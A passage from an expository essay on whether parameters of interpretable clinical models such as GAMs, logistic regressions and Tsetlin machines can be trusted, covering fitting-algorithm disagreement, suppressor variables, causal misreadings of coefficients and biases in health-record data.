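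### How the fitting algorithm changes the curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets. Four of the best had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves could contradict each other. On the COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, one algorithm's curve showed that the length of a previous stay in custody had no effect on the risk of reoffending, while another's showed the risk rising steeply with it.

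The disagreement about race is more serious. The standard EBM improves the curve for each input in turn, so every input can account for some of the remaining error. The researchers also built a version that always improves whichever curve reduces the error most. In this version, the curves for strong inputs tend to include the effects of weaker inputs correlated with them. The two models had almost the same AUC (0.743 and 0.745), but the standard EBM showed a clear effect of race and the other version showed almost none. An auditor who saw only the second model might conclude that race played no part, although the model could have learned the same pattern through other inputs.

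The second version was also less accurate for some minorities. Its loss, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities, was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the loss was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Census data on income provide somewhat better evidence. On those data, the loss was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category.

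Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects across many inputs when the aim is to find bias. This makes sense for a first search, since a visible effect prompts someone to investigate. But the model's curve for race can also include the effects of correlated inputs, so its size doesn't measure discrimination.

To test which algorithms recover the true curves, the researchers kept the inputs from real records and generated new outcomes from known curves. Each algorithm tended to do best when the known curves came from that same algorithm. Similar accuracy did not guarantee equally trustworthy curves. On the pneumonia records described earlier, splines and an algorithm that favours flat steps had almost the same AUC for the real outcomes (0.852 and 0.853). The researchers also scored how well each algorithm recovered the known curves, from 0 for the worst algorithm's result to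 100 for the best's. In the worst of five tests, the splines scored 4 and the flat-step algorithm scored 64.

These tests also raise doubts about sudden jumps in a learned curve. In real intensive-care records, the EBM's risk curve dips near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But in the tests, tree-based models also learned a jump at 225 when the known curve was smooth. Before interpreting a jump as evidence about treatment, an analyst should check whether other algorithms find it too, though splines may smooth away a real jump.

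### Bands and missing values

Some differences between parameters come from how the modeller prepares the inputs. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 50 to 90 and the log-odds rise by 0.04 a year. With two bands, under 75 and 75 or over, the older band gets a coefficient of about 0.8, because its members are 20 years older on average. If the modeller splits off a band for ages 65 to 74 and uses the under-65s as the reference, the coefficient for the same older patients rises to about 1.0, because the reference group is now younger.

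Filling in missing values can also make a parameter misleading. Chang and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death fell sharply at a PFratio of 332. PFratio measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood, and doctors often don't measure it in healthier patients. Someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332, so the low risk at that point describes patients who weren't tested. The spline model couldn't represent such a narrow dip, so it lowered the curve between about 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients who really had those values. Giving "not measured" its own category, with its own parameter, would avoid both problems.

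### Remedies for correlated inputs

Researchers have extended centring to models with pair terms by requiring each term to average zero over each of its inputs. This orthogonality constraint prevents a pair term from absorbing an effect that belongs to one input. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the ambiguity between correlated inputs.

Siems and colleagues address that ambiguity with a penalty. During training, they minimise

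prediction error + λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of inputs

where Corr is the correlation between two inputs' contributions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the housing data, the penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the error on new data by about 10%. Each input's importance also varied less between runs.

The penalty makes the model rely on some correlated inputs over others, but which ones it relies on can be arbitrary. When two inputs were identical, the model used only one, picked at random. When their correlation was 0.9, it used the truly predictive input more often. On the housing data, the importance of correlated inputs such as latitude and longitude clustered around two values, because some runs relied more on one input and some on the other. Someone who sees only one of these models gets a clear answer but doesn't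 learn that another run would have given a different one.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which the penalty makes the curves harder to understand:

y = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The formula can also be written as 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|/2. The last term is usually small because the inputs stay close together, so two rising lines, one for each input, would summarise the formula fairly well. But those lines would have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty discourages them. As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a non-linear way, much as a number and its absolute value do. A reader still couldn't tell what each input contributed.

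Another remedy is sparsity, or leaving out redundant inputs. This makes the model shorter, but in the artificial data two sets of three inputs worked well, and sparsity alone can't determine which is right. Zhang and colleagues leave that choice to experts. For a score in daily use, a doctor could reasonably prefer the input that is cheaper to measure. Sparsity is riskier when the aim is to find bias, since the COMPAS model that relied mostly on the strongest inputs was the one in which the effect of race was hidden.

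The remaining option is to examine the whole Rashomon set instead of one model. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat a GAM as a list of numbers, one for each band of each input. They approximate the region of all lists whose loss, including complexity penalties, is within 1% of the best. From this region they can calculate the smallest and largest importance an input has in any good model. On a diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important input throughout the region, which is much stronger evidence of its importance than ranking first in a single model.

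The method can also reveal that a feature of a curve is uncertain. Zhong and colleagues found a sudden dip near a PFratio of 330 in the same intensive-care database. Of the 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 had a downward jump there, but some of the others had an upward one. They think the jump is uncertain because the band contained only 0.012% of the cases. That would be about three patients if their dataset was the size that Chang and colleagues report. So few patients would be hard to reconcile with the explanation that many had a filled-in value of 332, unless the unstable band lies just beside that value.

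Users can also redraw a curve, and the program finds the closest model that is still in the set. In one test, a user wanted to remove a jump in the risk curve at a blood pressure of about 60, and the closest model in the set kept a small jump. Editing one model directly wouldn't have shown that removing the jump completely made the fit worse.

Zhang and colleagues consider this approach the best compromise at present. But the bands can be combined in so many ways that Zhong and colleagues don't yet know how a person could take them all in. A developer could also abuse the freedom to choose among good models, for example by picking the one with the flattest curve for race. And the hospital still has to use one model.

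### What is certain about the model in use

Defenders of input-tied parameters can reply that only the model in use matters. If that model adds 0.7 for diabetes, having diabetes raises a patient's score by 0.7, even if other models might add a different amount. Zhang and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a single model that behaves predictably may be enough for automating decisions, but not for understanding the data.

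The reply is strongest when conditions change. In the heart-failure example, coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4 give the same predictions as 2.8 and −2.0 as long as the two columns agree. If a new hospital fills in only the column from the admission notes, the first model adds 0.4 and the second adds 2.8, where both used to add 0.8. Tests on the old records could not have revealed this difference, because those records didn't determine the coefficients, but anyone who read the coefficients could have predicted it.

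Editing a model may not fully correct it when its inputs are related. Suppose a pneumonia model has inputs for asthma and for inhaler prescriptions, and the fitting algorithm has divided the misleading protective effect between them. Deleting the asthma term removes only part of the effect. If the hospital then retrains the model without asthma, the inhaler term may take on the part that was removed. The doctor knows exactly how the edit changed the formula, but still has to check related inputs to find out whether it solved the problem.

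Retraining can also change the reasons a hospital gives for a prediction. A patient's predicted risk might stay at 20% while the largest contribution moves from one kidney measurement to another. Each explanation would be correct for its own model, but neither would justify telling the patient that one measurement matters more than the other.

### Whether learned encodings avoid the problem

A network that learns an encoding can merge correlated inputs without dividing their effect between them. But ranking the inputs by importance still requires dividing it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes this problem in boosted trees, another kind of black box. Each split in a tree uses one input, and when several are nearly interchangeable, such as a tumour's radius, perimeter and area, the choice is effectively arbitrary. Changing the random seed can reorder the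 inputs in a SHAP ranking while accuracy stays about the same.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are collinear, no method of ranking them can always be faithful to the model, stable when someone retrains it, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. One model can rely more on the first of two collinear inputs while an equally good model relies more on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between the models unless it leaves the pair tied. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result covers rankings from readable models as well as black boxes. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging each input's importance over at least 25 models made reversals rare but left interchangeable inputs tied.

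The data determine an encoding even less, because rotating it can leave every prediction unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) adds that networks with nearly the same outputs don't necessarily have similar internal representations, although larger networks may tend to have them.

Sparse autoencoders reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred across random starting points. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more consistent features in 96 smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other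 runs, and the features that rarely reappeared had little effect on the language model's predictions. As a group, these unstable features also covered much the same part of the encoding in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same region into different features.

With neural networks, even a patient's predicted risk can depend on the training run. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compared repeated runs of neural networks and logistic regression on simulated patients and on GUSTO-I, a clinical dataset. Predicted risks for individual patients consistently varied more between runs of the networks than between runs of logistic regression, including when the training data stayed the same and only the random seed changed. For patients near a treatment threshold, that variation could change the decision.

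## Whether a parameter describes patients or only the model

Even if the data determine a parameter's value, that value can be read as describing the model or the patients. Suppose a logistic regression that predicts a complication has a coefficient of 0.7 for diabetes. The model adds 0.7 to the score of every patient whose record lists diabetes, as its formula shows. But a doctor may also take "+0.7" to mean that people with diabetes have the complication more often, or that preventing diabetes would prevent some complications. Neither of these claims about patients follows from the formula.

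*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear models and GAMs invite this mistake just as post-hoc explanations do. Its main example is an input that has nothing to do with the outcome but has a large weight in the best possible linear model.

### An uninformative input with a large weight

The model has to distinguish two equally common groups, Y = +1 and Y = −1, using two measurements:

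X₁ = Y + H₁
X₂ = H₂

H₁ and H₂ are random noise unrelated to Y. Guessing Y from X₂ alone would be right half the time. But if H₁ and H₂ are correlated, a model can use X₂ to estimate the noise in X₁ and subtract it. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, meaning an input that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

For bell-shaped noise, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹a. Here a = (1, 0) lists how strongly Y enters each input, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with the variances on its diagonal. Haufe and colleagues use variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If the correlation is 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.506, and the determinant of Σ is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.506² = 0.144. Inverting the matrix gives

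Σ⁻¹a = (0.5, −0.506) / 0.144 = (3.47, −3.51)

Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative input has the larger one.

The sum X₁ + kX₂ contains Y exactly once whatever k is, so the best k is the one that leaves the least noise. The variance of the noise is 0.8 + 1.012k + 0.5k², which falls from 0.8 at k = 0 to a minimum of 0.29 at k = −1.01. Using both inputs instead of X₁ alone raises the model's accuracy from 87% to 97%. This problem differs from concurvity because only one ratio of weights is best, and unlimited data would reveal it.

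Which of the two weights is larger depends on the units of measurement. If we divide each input by its standard deviation, the weights become 0.94 and −0.50. In this two-input problem, a suppressor's standardised weight is always the smaller one, but here it is still more than half the size of the other.

Haufe and colleagues also give a medical version, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to compare each reading with what is normal for the patient's age. Suppose that normal pressure rises by 0.5 mmHg a year, and that each mmHg above normal adds 0.04 to the log-odds. Then

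log-odds = constant + 0.04 × blood pressure − 0.02 × age

A 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 and an 80-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 have the same risk. But age has a negative coefficient, so a doctor might conclude that getting older protects people from the disease.

The coefficient describes something true about patients. Among people with the same blood pressure, the older ones have a lower risk because that pressure is less unusual at their age. Readers misinterpret the coefficient when they forget that it compares people with the same blood pressure.

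It could also lead someone to damage the model. A doctor who found the negative age term implausible might delete it, as the pneumonia researchers could delete the asthma term. The 80-year-old's predicted log-odds would then be 0.8 higher than the 40-year-old's, which means more than twice the odds, although their real risks are equal.

The same thing can happen with race or sex. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the best model adds X₁ and X₂ to get Y exactly. If X₂ were a protected characteristic, an auditor would find a large weight on it, even though the model's output would be statistically independent of it. Setting that weight to zero would make the output X₁, which does depend on X₂. An auditor therefore can't establish from the weight on race alone, even if it is zero, whether a model treats racial groups differently.

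Explaining a black box after it is trained has the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated the results of popular post-hoc methods for the first two-input problem and found that most assign importance to X₂. One common method shuffles an input's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model does. With the numbers above, shuffling X₂ lowers accuracy from 97% to 81%, so X₂ appears very important. The model does rely on X₂, so tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can't distinguish a suppressor from an informative input.

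### Turning weights into associations

In 2014, Haufe and others proposed a way to convert the weights of a linear model into numbers that do reflect associations. The method, known as Pattern, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

pattern = Cov(x) · w

Each entry of the result is the covariance between one input and the model's score. In the example, X₁ has a variance of 1.8 (1 from Y and 0.8 from the noise), so the entries are

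X₁: 1.8 × 0.70 − 0.506 × 0.71 = 0.91
X₂: 0.506 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.71 = 0

Wilming and colleagues prove that the suppressor drops out for any correlation and any variances in this problem. Age drops out of the blood-pressure model too. The negative age term exactly offsets the effect of age on blood pressure, so patients with high scores are no older on average than patients with low scores.

The Pattern values describe how each input varies with the score across patients, but nobody can calculate a patient's score from them. A hospital that published only these values would lose the main advantage of a white-box model, so they are useful alongside the coefficients but not as a replacement.

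Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, compared Pattern with raw weights and post-hoc methods. They generated 100 artificial datasets at each of five signal levels. Every dataset had 1,000 cases and 64 inputs, arranged as an 8-by-8-pixel image. The two classes differed only in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distracting signal, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and all the pixels had correlated noise. The upper-right pixels were therefore suppressors, useful only for removing the distraction from the upper left.

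The researchers trained logistic regressions on 800 cases from each dataset and tested them on the other 200. The class signal made up between 0% and 8% of the mixture. At 0% the models did no better than chance, and at 8% they classified almost every case correctly. Each method ranked the pixels by importance, and the researchers scored the ranking by AUC, which here is the probability that an informative pixel ranks above an uninformative one.

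At the highest signal level, Pattern and three related methods scored close to perfect. The raw weights scored consistently lower and gave substantial importance to the upper-right corner even when the classifier was nearly perfect. SHAP did moderately well, while LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, and the shuffling methods stayed at about 0.6. But the raw weights were not the worst option. A separate comparison tested methods that explain single predictions of a neural network. The gradient, which equals the weights when the network is linear, came third, behind two extensions of Pattern.

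Pattern succeeded partly because the researchers defined an informative pixel as one statistically associated with the class, and covariance measures that association in linear data like these. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the other methods fail to measure association than that Pattern measures importance in a broader sense. Wilming and colleagues also say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

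### Extending the method to curves

A suppressor in a GAM has a curve instead of a weight. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, introduce PatternGAM, which adapts Pattern to such curves. Its basic quantity is

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

where fᵢ is the curve for input i, ŷ is the predicted probability and g(ŷ) is the total score. If patients for whom the curve is high don't tend to have high total scores, aᵢ is close to zero.

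Curves can have very different scales, which makes these values hard to compare. Clark and colleagues therefore add a second step. For each input, they train a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the height of that input's curve and nothing else. They then redraw the curve as

new curve = bᵢ × fᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

where bᵢ and dᵢ are the slope and intercept of the small regression. In the blood-pressure example, the age curve is a falling line. Age alone doesn't predict the disease, so b is zero and the new curve is flat.

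In slides from March 2026, they show three kinds of input in a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients:

| Their name for it | Role in the GAM | Association with death on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | Barely used | Predictive |
| Classical suppressor | Used | None |
| Negative suppressor | Used in one direction | Somewhat predictive, in the opposite direction |

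Negative suppressors may be the more common problem, because few entries in a medical record are completely unrelated to death. They are also more misleading, since a doctor who relied on the GAM's curve would get the direction of the association wrong. The name "indirect cause" is too strong for what the comparison can establish, because a GAM would also barely use a measurement that duplicates another one, whether or not it causes anything.

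PatternGAM's formula lets the second step stretch, flatten or flip a curve but not change its shape. If blood pressure is most dangerous at both extremes but the GAM's curve for it is a rising straight line, the new curve will still be a straight line. And if the GAM's curve for an input is completely flat, the new curve will be flat too, however predictive the input is.

Both Pattern and PatternGAM's single-input curves can also miss inputs that are informative only in combination. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct a case with three inputs:

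x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The outcome is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. x₃ is a suppressor because a model needs it only to remove d from x₁ and x₂. None of the three inputs is associated with the outcome on its own, so testing individual associations would rule out x₁ and x₂ as well as x₃. The researchers' method, PatternLocal, applies the idea behind Pattern to a linear approximation of the model around a single case, and correctly gives x₃ no importance.

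### When the association is misleading

Haufe and colleagues treat an association with the outcome as necessary but not sufficient for most uses of an explanation. The asthma finding shows why it isn't sufficient. Asthmatic patients did die less often of pneumonia, so Pattern would also have linked asthma with lower risk. Pattern removes inputs with no association, but it can't distinguish an association that comes from the disease from one that comes from the treatment.

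An association may not be necessary either. In a classic example by the statistician Edward Simpson, which *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* analyses, the numbers of deaths are:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Women | 3 of 5 (60%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Everyone | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Treatment has no association with death overall, but a regression that includes sex gives treatment a negative coefficient. Treatment is statistically a suppressor, like age in the blood-pressure model. But if women are more likely both to die and to get the treatment, the coefficient is a better guide to whether the treatment works than Pattern's value of zero, which would hide a benefit.

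Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a real relationship can cancel out in this way but consider such cases largely irrelevant in practice. Exact cancellation is surely rare, but partial cancellation is much harder to dismiss in medicine, because doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, which makes those treatments look less effective than they are. For a treatment, a doctor should be wary of replacing the coefficient with the simple association. Choosing between the two requires knowing why the inputs are correlated, which can't be determined from the model or the data alone.

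### Why coefficients are not effects

Medical papers often describe their patients in the first table and list the coefficients of a regression in the second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why it is a mistake to interpret all of those coefficients in the same way, even if the model is correct. In their example, researchers want to know how HIV infection affects the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. They assume these causes and effects:

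- age → smoking, HIV and stroke
- smoking → HIV and stroke
- HIV → stroke

Age and smoking influence both HIV and stroke, so the researchers include all three inputs in a logistic regression. The coefficients then measure different things:

| Input | What its coefficient measures | Inputs needed to estimate its total effect |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | Effect that doesn't pass through HIV | Smoking, age |
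| Age | Effect that doesn't pass through smoking or HIV | Age |

A condition's coefficient can differ greatly from its total effect on patients. Suppose a model of a rare heart complication adds 0.3 to the log-odds for diabetes and 1.0 for kidney disease. Suppose also that diabetes causes kidney disease, so that half of diabetic patients have it, compared with a tenth of other patients. The coefficient of 0.3 corresponds to a 35% increase in the odds. But diabetic patients are also more likely to have kidney disease, so their overall risk is about 2.1 times as high as other patients'. Someone who used the coefficient to estimate the benefit of preventing diabetes would get far too low a figure. Including kidney disease in the model is still reasonable, because it improves the predictions.

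An unmeasured cause introduces further errors. Suppose unrecorded chronic stress leads people to smoke and also raises their risk of a stroke. The smoking coefficient then includes some of the effect of stress. The age coefficient is wrong too, even if age and stress are unrelated in the population. If older people are more likely to smoke, young smokers are more likely than old ones to have another reason for smoking, such as stress, so the model underestimates the effect of age. The HIV coefficient remains correct in this example because stress is connected with HIV only through smoking.

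So a single model can give a valid effect for one input and misleading numbers for the rest. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to using regression for prediction and for choosing interventions, explains that estimating the effect of a different input generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, advises against reporting the coefficients of inputs included only for adjustment. Unlike the model in the HIV study, a clinical risk score may not have even one coefficient that measures a total effect, because its developers usually choose inputs that improve prediction.

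Westreich and Greenland worry that wanting a tidy table of coefficients may lead researchers to choose a model that is too rigid, when splines, many interactions or black-box methods would fit better. Researchers can still report a readable result from a more flexible model, for instance by comparing the predicted risk of people who smoke a pack a day with that of non-smokers. Estimating the effect of a treatment therefore requires the right inputs and correct assumptions about causes, but not parameters that correspond to individual inputs.

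### What an entry in the record stands for

So far, "diabetes" has meant the disease, but in a hospital database it usually means that someone entered a code for it. That requires the patient to see a doctor, the doctor to test for the disease, and someone to record the result. "Diabetes: no" therefore covers both people without the disease and people whom nobody tested. Where hospitals are paid according to diagnoses, staff have a financial reason to record some conditions more thoroughly than others. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use and Reuse*, discuss the general problem that doctors create records mainly to manage a patient's care, which affects how suitable the data are for other uses.

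Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how much information comes from the process of care. For 233 of the tests (86%), a doctor's order for the test was by itself associated with whether the patient survived the next three years. For 118 of the 174 tests whose results they compared with data on when doctors ordered them (68%), the timing, such as the time of day, the day of the week and how often, predicted survival more accurately than the result.

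The amount of data also depends on how ill a patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had graded as class 4 (severely ill) before their operation had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in class 1 (healthy). The study *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes the same bias and notes that doctors often order a test because they suspect a problem.

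An input called "blood gas test: yes" could therefore have a large coefficient even if the test's result added nothing to the prediction, because the input reflects a doctor's suspicion. That suspicion is useful for prediction, and Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers can learn about patients' health by modelling the process of care explicitly. But the coefficient depends on when doctors at a particular hospital order the test. If another hospital tests everyone on arrival, the input no longer indicates suspicion, and the model will overestimate the risk of most patients there.

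Even uncommon errors in codes can matter. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automated analysis of pneumonia records with a carefully checked version of the same data. The automated analysis came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the death rate.

These problems affect neural networks at least as much, since a network can also learn from test orders and their timing. With named inputs, a doctor can at least ask what each one stands for. But a familiar name like "diabetes" can make the doctor less likely to ask, because it looks like a fact about the patient's body. Lipton's requirement that inputs be intelligible is therefore stricter than it seems, since the reader has to know both what the word means and how the entry gets into the record.

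### Whether an exact account of the model is enough

Defenders of white-box models can reply that they promised only an exact account of the calculation. Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they misstate what a model does, and a logistic regression's coefficients don't. On this view, readers are at fault when they misinterpret a suppressor's coefficient or commit the Table 2 fallacy. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for instance when looking for faults in it, but they argue that nobody can understand a model properly without considering the data behind it.

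The reply succeeds for some of the clinical uses described earlier. A doctor can still correct the score for a wrong diabetes entry, whatever the 0.7 stands for. A developer can also read from the formula which inputs the hospital has to collect. Predicting how the model will behave in a new hospital requires the formula and some knowledge of that hospital's records, but no theory of what causes the disease.

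A doctor may want to adjust a score for something the model leaves out, such as frailty. Because frailty is correlated with age, the age coefficient probably already includes part of its effect. Adding the full effect of frailty to an 85-year-old's score would then count that part twice. A doctor can see from the formula that frailty is missing, but not how much of its effect the other terms already include.

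An exact account of a model is only a start for checking it against medical knowledge. A surprising negative coefficient may come from a suppressor, from effective treatment, from the way staff record a condition, or from an error in the data. A doctor should keep the term if it is a suppressor and may need to change it in the other cases. The pneumonia researchers could interpret the asthma term because they knew that asthmatic patients went to intensive care, a fact the formula didn't include. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject a good model because it relies on an input they know to be unrelated to the disease. Experts may also come to believe in a false connection if model after model gives the same suppressor a large weight.

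Haufe and colleagues concede that simple models can be easier to interpret because they have fewer inputs to investigate. This is an advantage over a learned encoding, since a team can draw a causal diagram for eight named inputs and ask where each might mislead, but can't draw one for 32 unnamed coordinates. A hospital could also display each input's coefficient next to its simple association with the outcome. If the two have opposite signs, someone should find out why before changing the model or drawing a medical conclusion.

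An exact account of how a model reached its score is least adequate for deciding how to treat a patient. In the readmission model described earlier, amoxicillin added 0.20 to one patient's log-odds, so not prescribing it would lower the score by that amount. But doctors prescribe amoxicillin for infections, so its entry in the record may well indicate an infection, and leaving the infection untreated could make the patient more likely to return to hospital.

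## Interactions, long rule lists and sequences

A coefficient is hard to interpret even when each input adds its own amount to the score. But inputs often interact, as when two drugs are safe separately and dangerous together. A model can represent such an interaction and still tie every parameter to named inputs, though a doctor may then have to read several parameters together to understand the effect of one input.

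### Terms for pairs of inputs

Take an invented model of the risk of serious bleeding, in which A and B are 1 for patients who take two particular drugs and 0 for everyone else:

log-odds = −3.0 − 0.5A − 0.3B + 2.0AB

| Drugs taken | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| A only | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| B only | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| Both | −1.8 | 14% |

Adding drug A to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk if the patient doesn't take drug B, but quadruples it if they do. A doctor who read only drug A's coefficient, −0.5, would think that the model treats the drug as protective for all patients.

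Centring the terms doesn't solve this. If doctors prescribe the two drugs independently, drug A's own term is its average effect, −0.5 + 2.0p, where p is the share of patients who take drug B. That average is −0.3 in a hospital where 10% take drug B and +0.3 in one where 40% do. The two hospitals could report opposite signs for drug A, even though the four risks in the table are the same in both.

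Reading all four rows avoids the mistake, and for one pair that is easy. But k inputs have k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of three-way combinations grows faster still:

| Inputs | Pairs | Combinations of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

With yes/no inputs, each pair needs one extra number. If the inputs are measurements divided into ten bands, each pair needs a table of 100 values, so 50 inputs need 122,500 values. To find the effect of one input, a reader would have to consult that input's curve and 49 tables. The pneumonia model stayed readable because its developers kept only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

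### How a Tsetlin machine votes

A model can search for the combinations it needs, of any size, and store them as rules instead of listing every pair. The Tsetlin machine does this, and *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (Halenka, Granmo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The modeller first turns every input into yes/no columns, with one column per cut-off for a measurement, such as "more than one tumour" and "more than three tumours". Each column supplies two literals, the statement and its negation. A clause joins some literals with "and", so it matches a patient only if all of them are true. Some clauses vote for an outcome and others against it. The machine adds up the votes of the matching clauses and predicts the outcome with the highest total.

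Training determines which literals belong in which clause. Each clause has a counter for every literal, called a Tsetlin automaton, and includes the literal while the counter is in the upper half of its range. When a clause correctly matches a patient, the counters of the literals true for that patient tend to rise, which makes the clause more specific. When it matches a patient it shouldn't, the counters of literals false for that patient rise until one of those literals joins the clause and stops it from matching.

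The clauses also share the work. Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, a software library for these models, give the rule. For a patient with a given outcome, each clause belonging to that outcome is adjusted with probability

(T − v)/2T

where v is the outcome's current vote total, limited to between −T and T, and T is a target that the modeller sets. If T is 38 and the total is 19, the probability is 25%. Once the total reaches 38 it is zero, so that patient no longer changes those clauses, and other patients shape them instead. The votes only have to be right in total, and an individual clause can be a poor rule.

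Each counter is an input-tied parameter, since it belongs to one literal in one clause. In the notation of the bleeding model, the clause "A and not B" is the product A(1 − B), or A − AB. A Tsetlin machine is therefore a sum of interaction terms over named inputs. Twenty yes/no inputs allow about 3.5 billion possible clauses, because each input can appear as itself, negated or not at all.

Thambawita and colleagues demonstrate the method on artificial data with 12 inputs, where the answer is yes when exactly one of the first two inputs is yes. Although 40% of the training labels were wrong, the machine learned the two correct rules, "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first". A logistic regression without a pair term could do no better than chance. But training may not find an interaction even when the machine can express it. Halenka and colleagues tried two harder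 artificial problems built on interactions, with 20 inputs and 500 cases each, and their machines were right only 44% and 51% of the time.

### Eighty clauses for bladder cancer

Bladder cancer that hasn't grown into the muscle returns in up to 70% of patients. Abbas, Soomro and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Clinical Rule Discovery for NMIBC Recurrence through Tsetlin Machines*, used data on 330 patients from a UK trial to predict whether the cancer would return within three years of surgery. They trained a Tsetlin machine with 80 clauses on four-fifths of the patients. Three of its clauses are:

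- a hospital stay of more than three days and more than three tumours: a vote for recurrence
- a quality-of-life score between 0.41 and 0.49 and a surgeon below consultant grade: a vote for recurrence
- a consultant surgeon: a vote against recurrence

A doctor can check each of these against medical knowledge. Having many tumours is an established risk factor, and the trial had found fewer recurrences after operations by experienced surgeons. The long hospital stay is less familiar, but Abbas and colleagues suggest it may indicate a complicated operation. The second clause looks suspicious because there is no obvious reason why a score of 0.45 should matter when scores of 0.40 and 0.50 do not. The clause may fit a coincidence in the training data.

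The overall results also suggest overfitting. The machine was right for about 98% of the training patients and 80% of the test patients, which means that many clauses fit the training patients much better than new ones. Abbas and colleagues see minimal overfitting because test accuracy stayed steady as training continued, but that is only evidence that further training did no harm.

The machine had an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.78 for XGBoost, 0.60 for logistic regression and 0.42 for the European risk tables that doctors use. F1 combines the share of recurrences a model finds with the share of its predicted recurrences that are correct, here averaged over both outcomes. The lead over XGBoost means little, since a fifth of the patients is only 66 people and one or two of them could account for it. The lead over logistic regression is larger and fits the idea that combinations matter, but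 the study didn't include a GAM with pair terms, which might have captured those combinations too.

Abbas and colleagues warn against using any clause by itself as a clinical rule. Other votes can outweigh that of a clause that matches a patient, and they print only two of the clauses that matched one patient whose cancer returned. The length of the full list is uncertain, but one printed clause is numbered 149, so the software may have learned 80 clauses for each of the two outcomes, or 160 in all.

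### When the list is too long to read

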